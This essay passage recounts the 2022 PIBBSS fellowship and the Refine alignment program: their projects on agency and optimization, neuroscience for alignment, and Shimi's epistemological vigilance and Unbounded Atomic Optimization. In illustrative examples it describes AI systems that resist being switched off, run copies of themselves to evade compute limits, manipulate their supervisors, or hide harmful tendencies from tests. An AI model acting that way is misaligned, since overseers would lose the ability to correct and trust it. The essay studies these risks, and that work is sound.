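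Some of the five projects gained momentum, but the results varied more than in the other areas. The organizers found that success correlated strongly with how much machine learning the fellow knew beforehand. The program's lectures on information theory and reinforcement learning didn't make up for a lack of prior knowledge.

The most obvious explanation for the correlation is that a fellow needs to know both fields to translate between them. That would count against PIBBSS's design, which paired fellows with mentors partly so that one person wouldn't have to know both. Another explanation is that the successful fellows may have been doing good machine-learning research to which their original disciplines contributed little. The correlation fits both explanations. To tell them apart, someone would have to check whether a machine-learning researcher without the fellow's background could have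 done each successful project.

In retrospect, mentors were also noticeably less excited about the prosaic projects than about the rest. The problems with translation may have disappointed them, or the ideas may have been weaker to start with. With only five projects, nobody could separate the quality of the ideas from the difficulty of the transfer, and one more success would have changed the success rate by 20 percentage points. The finding is plausible and worth acting on, but it rests on the observations of people who were there rather than on measurement.

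The fellowship had the most trouble with prosaic alignment, which the organizers considered very likely to be critically important because it is the closest to practical plans for making advanced AI safe. PIBBSS took these difficulties as a reason to teach more machine learning and keep trying.

PIBBSS gave no success rate for the four remaining projects, two on machine-learning ethics and two experimental projects on applied alignment. It acknowledged that many other people already worked in both areas, which made the case for adding these projects less obvious. It argued that philosophically careful work on ethics could draw attention to neglected questions and bring well-argued disagreement about AI risk into the discussion. It recognized a danger of "safety-washing" in the experimental projects, in which researchers make AI more capable and present the work as safety research, but judged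 that the two fellows were sufficiently aware of this.

### Why there was so little to read

The organizers' main criticism of the program was that the research had led to too few outputs that other people could read. They were fairly happy with the progress, but little of it was public by the end of the summer. They thought the most important improvement would be to give fellows more help and encouragement to write up their work sooner.

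They partly blamed academic incentives. Doctoral students need papers, and Alignment Forum posts do little for an academic career. Fellows across the cohort tended to aim for something like a paper even when they could have posted a shorter account of an idea much earlier, which delayed the point at which people outside the project could criticize or improve on it. Fellows' outside careers could also affect which topics they chose and how much time they spent on them. Gajdova had told one prospective applicant, who wanted to split a fellowship among three part-time people, that PIBBSS needed a nearly full-time commitment, but some fellows evidently had trouble giving that much time.

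Papers suited PIBBSS's aim of building links with other disciplines, since a biologist is much more likely to read a biology journal than the Alignment Forum. The best approach is probably to write a short post during the summer and a paper later, and the organizers did plan to encourage intermediate outputs. They also planned to be more careful about accepting people with conflicting obligations, but this is harder to reconcile with the program's purpose, since most working academics have such obligations and PIBBSS existed largely to reach them.

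The shortage of outputs made the retrospective hard to check. It named three lines of work that the organizers were particularly excited about: how brains shape their own rewards, goal-directed behavior as a dynamical system, and how well people could resist manipulation by future AI systems. In the comments, one reader asked why it didn't link to any of this work, and another guessed that there was nothing to link to yet.

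The organizers replied that they had written the post mainly for people running similar programs and had deliberately left out individual projects. Much of the work was unpublished. Some fellows had submitted manuscripts to academic venues, while others wanted to develop their ideas further or first check whether publishing them could do harm. Some projects were meant only to inform the mentor's own research. However, one of the two teams working on dynamical systems had already posted two updates on the Alignment Forum. The organizers preferred to let fellows and mentors decide what to publish and when, and they offered to discuss a more detailed evaluation with anyone assessing the projects, within some limits on what they could share.

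These are reasonable grounds for not publishing a particular project, and long collaborations may have little to show after three months. But these reasons don't explain why the post left out the two updates that were already public. Without a list of the 6 to 10 fellows who had made interesting progress, or of what each had found, readers in December 2022 had to take the retrospective's most important number on trust.

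## What the 2022 PIBBSS fellows produced

One project from the 2022 fellowship is much easier to follow than the rest because its team posted their plans in June and their unfinished mathematics in August. The team consisted of two alignment researchers, Ramana Kumar and Abram Demski, and two doctoral students in logic and philosophy of science, Josiah Lopez-Wild and Daniel Herrmann. They wanted to connect two ways of describing an agent, as something that picks the best option given its beliefs and as something that reliably moves the world towards a particular outcome.

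These posts are almost certainly the two updates on dynamical systems (systems that change over time according to fixed rules) that the organizers linked under their retrospective. PIBBSS described the team's subject as a "dynamical systems perspective on goal-oriented behavior and relativistic agency", but didn't name its members. In LessWrong's list of posts about PIBBSS, Herrmann's posts of 30 June and 5 August are the only pair by a 2022 team. They also fit the description, since the August post treats an agent as part of a dynamical system and argues that agency depends on the observer's point of view. The organizers did not say who was on the second dynamical-systems team or what it found.

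### Five possible projects

The June post described five projects and asked readers which looked most promising. The team then made a first attempt at each.

One project was to infer an agent's concepts from its choices. Representation theorems in decision theory show that if someone's preferences are consistent in certain ways, an observer can work backwards from those preferences to the person's beliefs and desires. The standard theorems assume that the observer already knows which distinctions the person makes. That is reasonable for a human choosing between an umbrella and a raincoat, but an AI system may divide up the world in ways that people don't. Recovering its categories from its behavior might help with eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. But the theorems start from a ranking of options, and an observer who doesn't share the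 agent's concepts can't say what the options are. The team suggested starting from observed actions instead, perhaps with extra information about how the agent works or how much computing power it uses.

Another project studied what alignment researchers call demons. Some prediction methods combine the forecasts of many small programs and give more weight to the ones that have been right. A program that predicts well could have aims of its own and, once it had gained enough weight, use its influence to pursue them. It isn't clear what happens when a predictor has no separate programs inside it. Someone could compute the weighted average in advance and store only the resulting probabilities, which would presumably be just as dangerous to rely on. The team hoped to find a way to tell from the probabilities alone whether they contain a demon.

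The project with the most obvious practical use started from the observation that people's preferences are inconsistent, incomplete and changeable. If there is no fact about what a person wants, an AI system that tries to find one might push the person towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Louis Narens and Brian Skyrms had studied the similar problem of comparing one person's gain with another's loss when no common scale measures both. They treated the comparison as a convention that people can settle on. The team proposed to treat one person who could develop in several directions as several people, and to use the same approach to trade off between them. One reader replied that reward modeling, which trains a system to predict people's preferences, can extract a usable utility function even from circular preferences. Another pointed out that preferences might exist but take a lot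 of effort to look up, so an AI system would have to decide which questions about them were worth that effort.

Herrmann and Lopez-Wild also wanted to find out which ideas in alignment rely on objective probabilities. They think a probability is somebody's degree of belief, so nothing is likely or unlikely apart from what someone knows. The team called this its vaguest project and doubted that it belonged in the fellowship, but the same view of probability became central to the August post on the remaining project.

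That project started from the fact that an agent can choose perfectly given its beliefs and still fail every time because those beliefs are wrong. The team wanted to know what has to be true for good choices to lead to success. Part of the answer may be a "grain of truth", which means the agent gives some probability to the correct account of the world and can therefore learn it. An agent could try to meet this condition by considering an enormous range of hypotheses from the start, as the idealized agent AIXI does, or by adding hypotheses later. Neither approach helps if one mistake can trap the agent permanently.

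### The trouble with expected utility

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. Its rule, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* puts it, is to choose the act with the highest expected utility. For an act *a*, this is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s*) × U(*a*, *s*)

where *s* ranges over the states the world might be in, P(*s*) is the agent's degree of belief in each state, and U(*a*, *s*) is how good the result would be for the agent. A 60% chance of something worth 10 and a 40% chance of something worth nothing have an expected utility of 6.

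Alignment researchers often describe a future AI system as an expected utility maximizer, hoping to predict what it will do. The team worried that this description rules out almost nothing. A rock maximizes expected utility if we choose a utility function that assigns the highest value to sitting still, or to rolling when something bumps it. An observer who can choose the utility function after seeing the behavior can describe almost any system this way.

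The theory is more informative if the observer already knows something the agent values, such as money. Suppose someone pays $1 to exchange an apple for an orange, then pays another $1 to exchange it back. Either this person is irrational, or they have no utility function over apples and oranges, or they don't prefer having more money with the same fruit. These constraints are fairly weak, and it is hard to know what would play the role of money for an unfamiliar AI system.

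A commenter on the June post objected that the theory does make a prediction, but a soft one. In the commenter's view, agency comes in degrees, and a system is more of an agent the better it does at some goal compared with the alternatives. This would resolve the rock example, since a rock sits still no better than anything else in its place would.

### Optimizing systems

The team turned to a definition by the alignment researcher Alex Flint that mentions neither beliefs nor desires. Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a wide range of possible configurations towards a much smaller target set, even when something disturbs it along the way. The range of starting points that lead to the target is called the basin of attraction. A marble in a bowl is a simple example, because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere inside the bowl and returns there after a nudge.

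A rock on flat ground doesn't meet the definition. It stays wherever someone puts it, so it has as many possible end points as starting points. The definition also allows for degrees of robustness. The team called a system more robust if it has a larger basin of attraction and if disturbances do less to stop it from reaching the target. They treated a disturbance as moving the system to a new starting point, so both parts of robustness depend on which starting points the system can recover from.

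An observer can therefore call the rock a utility maximizer, even though it is not an optimizing system. The marble is an optimizing system, but describing it in terms of beliefs and desires adds nothing. The interesting cases are systems for which both descriptions are useful.

### A worked comparison

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner has to return to its dock before its battery runs out. It can take a short route through a doorway or a long route around the outside of the house. In 100 equally likely starting situations, the door is open in 60 and the long route is clear in 90. If the robot picks a blocked route, it runs out of power. Reaching the dock is worth 10 and running out of power is worth 0.

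| Case | Expected utility of the doorway | Expected utility of the long route | Robot's choice | Situations in which it reaches the dock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot cares only about docking | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | Long route | 90 of 100 |
| The long route makes it late, and docking late is worth only 6 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 | Doorway | 60 of 100 |
| It cares only about docking, but wrongly believes the door is open 95% of the time | 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | Doorway | 60 of 100 |

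When the robot cares only about docking and has accurate beliefs, the two descriptions agree, because the expected utility of a route is its chance of success times 10. The route with the highest expected utility therefore also has the largest basin of attraction. More generally, if an agent assigns utility 1 to every outcome in the target set and 0 to all others, the expected utility of an act equals the probability that it leads to the target.

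If being late matters, the robot gives up reliability for speed. It is still choosing well, but an observer who only counted how often it reached the dock would underrate it. If its beliefs are wrong, it makes the best choice according to those beliefs and gets stuck in 40 situations out of 100, which makes it a mild version of the deluded agent that the team began with.

### Putting both descriptions in one model

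In the August post, the team tried to build a single mathematical model that contained both descriptions. The model's basic unit is a trajectory, one complete history of the system. For the robot, this would be its position at every moment, together with the state of the door, the battery and everything else that matters. The team assigned probabilities to whole trajectories because it makes little sense to ask how likely a position is without specifying a time. The probability that the robot is at a position at a certain time is the sum of the probabilities of all the trajectories that pass through that position at that time.

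If time moves in discrete steps, the model can include every sequence of configurations. A robot vacuum cleaner with 20 possible positions has 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 possible histories over three steps. Many of these are physically impossible, because the robot can't jump across the house, but the model can give them a probability of zero. This doesn't work with continuous time, because some important sets of trajectories would have no well-defined probability, so the team allowed only trajectories without jumps.

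Utility also belongs to whole trajectories. In some cases one can calculate it by adding up how good each moment is, but this isn't required, and an agent may care about the order in which things happen. To get from single trajectories to choices, the team used the decision theory of Richard Jeffrey, in which acts, states and outcomes are all propositions. In this model a proposition is a set of trajectories, such as all those in which the robot takes the doorway. Jeffrey's formula for how desirable a proposition *p* is, given the different ways *pᵢ* in which it could come true, is

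Des(*p*) = Σ P(*pᵢ* | *p*) × Des(*pᵢ*)

If the robot takes the doorway, it either docks, with probability 0.6 and value 10, or gets stuck, with probability 0.4 and value 0. The doorway is therefore worth 6, the same as before. A reader noticed that the team had mistakenly written P(*p* | *pᵢ*), which always equals 1, just as a die that shows a 2 certainly shows an even number. With that version, the doorway would be worth 10 however rarely the door was open. The mistake doesn't affect the argument, because the team correctly described the formula in words as an average weighted by probability.

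The model still lacked a definition of an act, and the team considered three. The agent could choose which set of trajectories comes true, as the robot does when it picks a route. It could choose the rules by which the whole system changes. Or it could simply be one part of the system, with no special power over it, in which case one would compare systems containing a good maximizer with systems containing a bad one. The first definition fits Jeffrey's theory best and the third fits it worst, but the third is the most realistic because an AI system runs on a computer inside the world it acts on. The team liked one reader's suggestion that the missing definition might be easy to supply by counting the agent's choice as a fact about the trajectory that has no effect until the agent acts.

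The team hoped to prove that giving an agent more acts to choose from makes the system it belongs to more robust. The robot example shows why this is plausible. If the robot can also check the door and take the long route when the door is shut, it will succeed in the 60 situations where the door is open and, if the two kinds of obstacle are unrelated, in 36 of the other 40. Its total is then 96, compared with 90 for the long route alone.

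But the claim isn't true without further conditions. Suppose a robot dislikes being late and at first can only take the long route, which gets it to the dock in 90 situations. If it can also use the doorway, it will, and the number drops to 60 even though the robot's preferences are now better satisfied. A theorem would have to assume something like an agent that has accurate beliefs and cares only about reaching the target. An extra option can't lower such an agent's best available chance of success, so the result is true but close to trivial. The team also wondered whether expected utility maximizers take shorter paths to their targets, as a good Rubik's cube program uses fewer turns than a poor one. This question may be more interesting, because path length could help distinguish a system that finds its target intelligently from one that merely ends up there. The August post left both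 questions open.

### Whose probabilities?

Flint's definition requires the target set to be small, and the team found they couldn't say what "small" means without referring to an observer. Some systems have a natural measure of size, such as distance or area, but many don't. The obvious substitute is probability, which makes a small target an unlikely one. This brings Flint's definition close to one by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who measured optimization by how improbable the result is, and the team thought the two were roughly equivalent under certain assumptions.

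However, how unlikely the target is depends on what the observer knows. The dock may cover only 1% of the floor, so someone who knows nothing about the robot might give it a 1% chance of finishing there. Someone who knows how the robot works will say 90%. The target isn't unlikely to this second person, so by the definition the robot stops being an optimizing system as soon as anybody recognizes it as one.

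One reader suggested asking how likely the target would be without the agent, or with an agent that acted at random. The team was sympathetic but didn't see a principled way to fill in the details. Without the robot, there may be nothing that could be at the dock, and a broken robot would give a different answer from one that moved randomly. They thought the idea worked best when the observer isn't sure whether an agent is present, because the observer then already has a probability for the case without one.

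Another reader proposed using entropy, a measure of how uncertain the final state is. A strong optimizer leaves little uncertainty, so entropy would be low. The team replied that entropy has a version of the same problem. For continuous quantities, the usual version of entropy depends on the coordinates used to describe the system, and the version that avoids this requires choosing a reference measure first.

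The team accepted that a system is an optimizer relative to some model of the world. They only wanted to know when thinking of something as a maximizer helps predict what will happen, and prediction always starts from what the predictor knows. That seems right, but it makes the original problem harder than the post acknowledged. If the probabilities are the robot's own, the robot that overestimates the door looks very reliable, since it expects to succeed 95% of the time. The model then no longer distinguishes choosing well from succeeding, although the two still differ in the actual house. Assessing success requires probabilities from someone with better information than the agent, and for very capable AI systems there may be no such person.

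Demski continued with a related idea in *Vingean Agency* (LessWrong, 24 August 2022), named after the writer Vernor Vinge. Someone playing a chess champion can predict that they will lose, but not which moves the champion will make. Similarly, we might regard something as an agent when we can predict its results better than its actions. This also makes agency depend on the observer, but it uses what the observer can and can't predict to say something definite about the system.

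The philosophers contributed substantially to the project, since Jeffrey's theory and the view of probability as belief both came from their discipline. The question and the definitions of optimization came from alignment. The philosophical ideas were comparatively easy to transfer because researchers in agent foundations had borrowed from decision theory for years. The team clarified the problem and built part of a model, but did not produce a result that someone could apply to an AI system.

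### What neuroscientists could add

Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Samuel Nellessen, who both had backgrounds in neuroscience and cognitive science, wrote a guide for students of these subjects who were considering AI safety. It first appeared on 15 June 2022 in Kirchner's newsletter, *On Brains, Minds, And Their Possible Uses*, and three days later on LessWrong under the PIBBSS tag. They recommended the PIBBSS fellowship but didn't present the guide as fellowship research. In an undated testimonial on *Connecting scientists*, the home page of Principles of Intelligence (PIBBSS's later name), Kirchner credits the program with helping him move from neuroscience into alignment.

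In *Brain enthusiasts in AI safety* (2022), Kirchner and Nellessen counted each researcher's Alignment Forum posts and looked up the subject of the researcher's most recent degree. Almost everyone with the most posts had studied computer science, mathematics or physics. The exceptions included Demski, Richard Ngo and Daniel Kokotajlo, along with a few people who worked on brains despite having a technical degree.

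There are two plausible explanations for this. Alignment may mostly need mathematical theory, in which case the field had attracted roughly the right people. Or the first researchers may have happened to be mathematicians and computer scientists, who then attracted others like themselves. The list would look the same either way, so we can't use it to decide which is right. Counting posts also favors people who write many short ones, and someone's most recent degree is a crude guide to what they know. One commenter had a computer science degree but had worked in a cognitive science laboratory, and the post's writers offered to change the entry.

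Kirchner and Nellessen gave different advice for each possibility. If the field mostly needs theory, a neuroscientist should learn to code, pick up some mathematics and expect their previous training to be of limited use. Findings about brains come with many qualifications and may not apply to minds much more capable than ours, and AI developers have little reason to copy the brain. A neuroscientist might still know a relevant fact that their colleagues don't, but would have to explain it in the field's technical language.

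If the field needs more experiments and observation, the same person should spend less time retraining. Kirchner and Nellessen thought that some useful projects might be easy because nobody with the right background had tried them. Neuroscientists already have methods for finding patterns in the activity of many cells at once, and some of these would probably work on artificial networks with little change. They also suggested studying people with amnesia to understand myopia, which in alignment means caring only about the near future. Even on this optimistic view, newcomers would have to write very clearly and be prepared for nobody to respond.

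The idea of applying neuroscience methods to artificial networks is the most convincing of these, because it doesn't require AI systems to resemble brains very closely. A method for finding groups of cells that are active together can be useful even if the groups do different things in a network than in a brain. A reader added that recent work in information theory could reveal interactions among several parts of a network that pairwise comparisons would miss. One of the writers agreed, and thought these methods might even work better on artificial networks, which are less noisy than brains. But outsiders had difficulty examining the inner workings of a model as large as GPT-3. Giving researchers special access would help, though some might use it to make models more capable.

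Another reader went further and proposed treating alignment as a branch of cognitive science. The reader argued that it would be useful to learn whether people have definite values, because researchers could then either try to align AI systems with those values or see that they need to restate the problem. The brain is finite, so the work should eventually end, though the reader admitted that it might not end in time. The question of whether people have definite values is close to the one about human preferences in the June post by Herrmann's team, and a neuroscientist and a philosopher could well have worked on it together.

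### Reward signals and human judgment

PIBBSS's organizers were particularly pleased with a project on "intrinsic reward-shaping in brains". In reinforcement learning, reward shaping means giving a system extra rewards for steps that are likely to lead to success, because it would learn too slowly from the final result alone. Animals face an extreme version of this problem. Natural selection favors animals that leave more descendants, but an animal can't wait to find out how many it will leave before it learns what to eat. Its brain has to supply rewards along the way, for things like sweetness, novelty or the company of others.

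A better understanding of how brains do this might help explain where human values come from. It might also help developers anticipate what an AI system will learn if it partly determines its own rewards, which would leave them with less control over the outcome. The organizers didn't name the fellow or describe a finding, so it is unclear which of these the project was about.

Kirchner and Nellessen recommended a series that Steve Byrnes had already published on related questions. Byrnes saw two ways that knowledge of the brain could help make a brain-like AI system safe. Developers could carefully design and monitor its goals and motivations, or they could work out how human social instincts function and build something similar. Both approaches require an account of how the brain decides what to reward. The series was independent of the fellowship, but it helps explain why alignment researchers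 wanted the fellow's results.

Another project investigated how easily future AI systems could corrupt people's judgment. Many AI safety plans rely on people to notice when something is wrong, but if a system can change what its supervisors believe or want, their approval is no longer good evidence that it is behaving well. Kirchner and Nellessen independently suggested two ways to use existing knowledge from psychology and the history of persuasion. Researchers could study what makes people susceptible to manipulation, or study how values have changed in the past so they can recognize when an AI system is changing them.

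PIBBSS described this project in a single phrase and reported no conclusions. Caution would make sense, since a detailed account of people's weaknesses would also help someone who wanted to exploit them. The organizers gave possible harm as one reason some fellows had delayed publication, but they didn't say whether it applied to this project.

The organizers listed only the subjects of most of the other work. The projects on the ethics of machine learning, for example, considered how AI affects what communities know, which values researchers trade off, and how the knowledge in a trained model relates to a scientific discovery. Without the arguments or results, a reader can't tell what the fellows' home disciplines contributed or whether the ideas would withstand criticism.

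### Introducing AI risk to other scientists

Some fellows spent part of their effort explaining alignment to colleagues in their own fields. One was organizing a workshop at the 2023 conference on artificial life, a field that studies living things by trying to recreate their properties in software, robots or chemistry. Artificial life researchers have long asked when a system counts as autonomous or as having goals. They have also seen selection produce unexpected behavior in their own work, so they are a natural audience for the comparison between evolution and AI training.

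The workshop was scheduled for 28 July 2023, the last day of the conference, which took place in Sapporo and online. Rory Greig, who worked at DeepMind, announced that it would have talks and a panel with established researchers from both fields. According to AI Safety 東京's *ALIFE 2023*, Greig organized the workshop and a separate session for research papers with Simon McGregor and Chris Buckley, researchers at the University of Sussex. PIBBSS hadn't said which organizer was the fellow.

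The research paper session was called "(In)human Values and Artificial Agency". In *Call for submissions* (2023), one of its organizers particularly encouraged AI safety researchers who wouldn't normally submit to the conference to do so, and offered $500 for the best presentation. A conference session suits academics better than a forum post and exposes alignment researchers to reviewers who don't share their assumptions.

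At least some people from alignment did attend. *Controlling creations* (2023), a participant's report on the last day, briefly profiles John Wentworth and Nora Ammann alongside Miguel Aguilera, a complex-systems scientist who helped organize the conference. This is evidence of contact between the fields, but showing that the contact led to research would take joint papers or people changing what they work on.

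Three other fellows were writing an introduction to AI risk for researchers who study natural systems, mainly physicists and biologists, but hadn't finished it as of December 2022. The idea made sense because much of the fellowship had gone into teaching, and a good text could reach far more people than a reading group. The three had recently been newcomers themselves, so they probably remembered which arguments had been hard to follow. A physicist may be comfortable with the mathematics of optimization but find it strange to talk about a program's goals, while a biologist may accept such talk easily but need more help understanding how a network learns. An introduction for both would have to address each difficulty without losing the readers who don't share it.

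## Refine's argument and how the program ran

Refine's participants had to find their own research questions, unlike most PIBBSS fellows. Adam Shimi modeled the program on startup incubators such as Y Combinator, which help founders build their own companies. The idea came mostly from his frustration at how slowly conceptual alignment research was growing, and partly from a project for an independent lab with Jessica Cooper.

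### Why Shimi wanted more approaches

In his Conjecture post of July 2022, Shimi argued that alignment needed many more people working from many more angles. He didn't think any current approach would be enough, but he expected several of them to be "productive mistakes", failed attempts that later researchers could build on. He also argued from the history of science that important discoveries in difficult fields usually come from combining evidence that people found by looking at a problem in different ways, and rarely from one genius who sees the answer.

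One of Shimi's sources was *Is Water H2O?*, a book by Hasok Chang about the history of chemistry. Chemists in the early nineteenth century disagreed for decades over whether water was HO or H₂O. They got partial answers by weighing substances, measuring volumes of gas and passing electric currents through water. But the chemists could experiment on water, so a mistaken theory would eventually conflict with a result. Alignment researchers have nothing equivalent to experiment on, so they may learn nothing from a mistaken idea for years. Shimi listed this among the reasons alignment is hard.

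He named three obstacles to producing more people with new approaches. Two were the influence of mentors' framings and the lack of feedback for people working alone, which made it hard to stay motivated. The third was that many people had false beliefs about what they needed to know before starting:

- **All the existing literature.** Shimi thought the field had more breadth than depth, so a newcomer could start with a few key ideas.
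- **Advanced mathematics and philosophy.** Much of the good conceptual work used only the basics of either.
- **A background in machine learning.** Newcomers could pick up the parts they needed, provided they didn't plan to do purely prosaic work.

That last condition was sensible, given how PIBBSS's prosaic projects went that summer.

### Epistemological vigilance

Refine's teaching ended up focusing mostly on two of Shimi's own ideas, according to his retrospective for Conjecture. One was epistemological vigilance, which in practice meant stating and questioning a method's hidden assumptions. In *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, Shimi credits the term to the philosopher Gaston Bachelard and its use in sociology to Pierre Bourdieu and two colleagues. His example was a researcher who asks children to sort their games into three categories the researcher chose in advance. If the children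 manage it, the researcher may conclude that the categories are real, although the children had no chance to suggest others.

Shimi listed six assumptions that usually help scientists and engineers but may fail for advanced AI.

| Assumption | Where it helps | Why it may fail for advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Boundedness: there is a known limit on what a design must withstand | Engineers can estimate the greatest load on a bridge | Nobody knows how capable a system might become |
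| Direct access: researchers can examine what they study | Physicists can probe a fluid and check their theories against it | The systems that matter most don't exist yet |
| Iteration: people can safely fail and try again | Apollo engineers tested parts until they stopped breaking | One failure could be irreversible |
| Relaxed ergodicity: the range of present behavior is a good guide to the future | Physicists can predict the state of a gas in a box | A powerful system can bring about situations that used to be very unlikely |
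| Closedness: researchers can study something apart from its surroundings | Experimenters can isolate one effect in a laboratory | A system may exploit something the researchers left out of their model |
| Newtonian behavior: interventions have simple, predictable effects | An object accelerates when someone pushes it | A system that meets an obstacle may reach the same result another way |

Suppose a developer puts a model through 1,000 simulated tasks, finds some harmful actions, and trains the model until it stops taking them. Someone practicing epistemological vigilance would ask what the simulation leaves out. They would also ask whether training removed the model's tendency to do harm or only kept it from showing in tests, and whether the developer could recover from being wrong about this. The developer may have good answers. Shimi wanted researchers to argue for whichever of the six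 assumptions they rely on, but didn't insist that all six are false.

None of these problems is unique to alignment. Geologists can't observe the past, and attackers sometimes break secure software by measuring a processor's power use, which the software's designers had left out of their model. Shimi thought alignment was unusual because all six assumptions fail together, and each failure makes the others worse. If there is no known limit on what a system can do, there is no known limit on the damage from a failed first attempt. That makes it unsafe to wait until the system exists and learn by trial and error, so researchers have to start before they have anything to examine.

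The claim about iteration is probably the most disputable, because it applies only to systems so capable that people couldn't recover from a failure. Developers can make mistakes with weaker systems and correct them. How much they learn that way depends on how similar those systems are to the dangerous ones, and people who disagree about prosaic alignment often disagree about how similar they are.

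### Unbounded Atomic Optimization

Shimi introduced the other idea in Conjecture's *Abstracting The Hardness of Alignment* (2022), which appeared on 29 July, just before the program began. He had noticed that alignment researchers described very different disasters that nonetheless had a lot in common. "Unbounded Atomic Optimization" was his name for what they shared, and each word has a specific meaning:

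- **Optimization** is pushing the world towards a particular set of states. Shimi adapted this from Alex Flint's definition, which Herrmann's team was also using that summer.
- **Unbounded** means that the amount of optimization is finite but has no known limit.
- **Atomic** means that people can't in practice interrupt the process before it finishes. The word comes from distributed computing, where no other process can observe an atomic operation half done.

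One of Shimi's examples was a system with the modest goal of producing 20 billion paperclips a year in the United States, which he put at about twice the current amount. A company could do this by building more factories. But if the system must also make the result extremely reliable and keep it that way, it has a reason to protect production against metal shortages, bankruptcy, changes in the law and anyone who might switch it off. Each precaution makes success slightly more likely, so a system with no clear limit on its abilities could keep adding them, which makes it dangerous despite its modest goal. In Shimi's extreme case, it restructures the Earth for paperclip production.

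A system doesn't have to be fast to be atomic. In one familiar scenario, an AI system improves itself so quickly that nobody has time to react. In others, people can see what is happening but can't reach the worldwide agreement needed to stop it. Shimi complained that critics often dismissed AI risk because they found the first scenario implausible, and replied that Unbounded Atomic Optimization must be at least as probable as any single scenario that includes it. This is correct, but it doesn't establish how probable a catastrophe is because, as Shimi acknowledged, there also has to be something wrong with the goal.

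The idea was useful for Refine because researchers could get different versions of the alignment problem by filling in its details differently. Prosaic alignment researchers assume that the optimization will come from neural networks. Steve Byrnes assumed it would come from algorithms like those in the human brain. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's early work was about hand-written programs that improve themselves. Andrew Critch was concerned with a whole economy that nobody can stop. A participant could look for an assumption that nobody had tried and see what problem resulted.

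However, the concept is much vaguer than its name suggests. Shimi conceded that he hadn't properly defined an amount of optimization, which makes it hard to say whether one system does more of it than another, or whether a proposed limit is low enough. The concept also assumes a particular view of the problem. Someone who thinks the main danger is people misusing obedient AI systems wouldn't naturally start from it. Shimi wanted to commit participants to as little as possible while still directing them towards what he saw as the hard part of alignment. These aims conflict, because directing participants towards the hard part commits them to his view of which part is hard.

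### Choosing the participants

When Shimi opened applications in April 2022, he was looking for people who were "relentlessly resourceful", a phrase the investor Paul Graham had used for good startup founders. Such people persist but change their approach when it isn't working. Shimi saw this in the conceptual researchers he admired, who could stay confused about a question for a long time without giving up or hiding the confusion behind premature mathematics.

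Shimi's second criterion was access to unusual ideas. He wanted people who had something besides alignment to draw on, and he illustrated this with a story from the game designer Jesse Schell about a professional juggler who had taken his best moves from a ballet, a flock of geese and a paper-punch machine. Other jugglers copied the moves badly because they were looking only at him.

Understanding of alignment came third. Shimi thought it could help people start faster but could also narrow their sense of which ideas were reasonable, and he assumed that anyone who applied would understand the problem a little. By contrast, the ideal applicant to SERI MATS that spring already knew about as much as someone who had completed the AGI Safety Fundamentals course, and applicants answered selection questions written for particular mentors (SERI, 2022).

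Refine applicants could expect a first response in about a week and a decision in about a month, with a work task in between. Shimi didn't give the number of applicants in his posts launching, explaining or reviewing the program, so its acceptance rate can't be compared with PIBBSS's. He had planned for four or five participants and took five: Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Paul Bricman. Four were from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia. Two were already deeply involved in alignment research, two had thought about the problem a lot on their own, and one was relatively new to it.

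This group was well informed about alignment, even though the program ranked such knowledge last. Shimi had advertised mainly on websites and chat servers popular with effective altruists and the rationalist community around LessWrong, and he later blamed this for the lack of variety among applicants.

### Three months at Refine

The program ran from August to October 2022, first in France and then at Conjecture's London office. Shimi had planned to hold all of it in London, but starting in France avoided an administrative problem that would have forced some participants to join remotely. Participants received about $3,000 a month after tax, and the program paid for their travel and housing. They didn't have to work on Conjecture's research agendas or Shimi's, or stay with the company afterwards.

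In April Shimi expected to spend a month on existing views of alignment and about two months on new ideas, but by July he had cut the first part to two weeks. Before arriving, participants read five posts that described the alignment problem in very different ways, by Critch, John Wentworth, Evan Hubinger, Paul Christiano and Nate Soares. He planned to cover the history and philosophy of science, including epistemological vigilance, in the first week, and a map of conceptual alignment research and Unbounded Atomic Optimization in the second.

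The other ten weeks followed a cycle in which a participant developed an idea and discussed it with Shimi, who asked what it assumed, what was interesting about it and where it failed. If the idea led to a better question, the participant continued with that question. If the idea was irrelevant, less urgent than other work or impossible to extend, they wrote up what they had learned and started on something else.

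For example, suppose a participant proposed penalizing an AI system for using more computing power than it started with. Discussion might show that the proposal depends on developers always being able to measure how much the system uses, which they can't do if the system persuades someone to run a copy elsewhere. That could lead to the more general question of which resources a system would want and how anyone could detect it acquiring them. Or the participant might find no way to improve the proposal and write a short account of why it fails.

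Shimi was the only mentor. He called himself a generalist, meaning that he could see strengths and weaknesses in nearly any approach without steering participants towards his own specialty. Having a single mentor saved the time of established researchers, who were scarce, but it also made all five participants depend heavily on his judgment about which ideas to drop. They could get other opinions from researchers at Conjecture and elsewhere in London, which probably helped.

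Shimi also held blog-post days, on which participants finished and published a post. The first was on 12 August, after only a week of reading and discussion. LessWrong's *Refine* lists his announcement of the second on 20 August. For the third, he told participants on a Monday that their posts were due that Friday, 16 September. One participant, who was trying out a research support role, didn't write anything. *Refine's Third Blog Post Day/Week* explains that the aim was mainly to get feedback, and that in October participants would work much more on making their ideas easy to follow.

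Shimi worried about how constant judgment would affect people whose work might show no results for years. He planned to evaluate participants when choosing them and again when reviewing the program, but to concentrate on helping them in between. He wanted each person to finish with a research bet worth another six months of work and good enough to attract funding. The program would help them write grant applications or find jobs.

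Five established researchers (Byrnes, Hubinger, Wentworth, Vanessa Kosoy and Ramana Kumar) agreed to look at the work of at least a few participants and say whether it excited them. Their opinions would carry weight with funders, and they disagreed with each other enough that an unusual idea had a fair chance of appealing to one of them. But Hubinger and Wentworth were also MATS mentors that summer. Refine was trying to produce work that didn't resemble existing agendas, and most of its judges already had agendas of their own, so they might have mistaken a really new approach for a misunderstanding of the problem.

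### Whether variety helps if most ideas are poor

A simple calculation supports Shimi's argument. If each new agenda independently has a 2% chance of containing something important, the probability that at least one of *n* agendas does is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. That is about 10% for five agendas and 64% for fifty. Funding many attempts can therefore make sense even if nearly all fail, though one cohort of five would probably produce nothing important.

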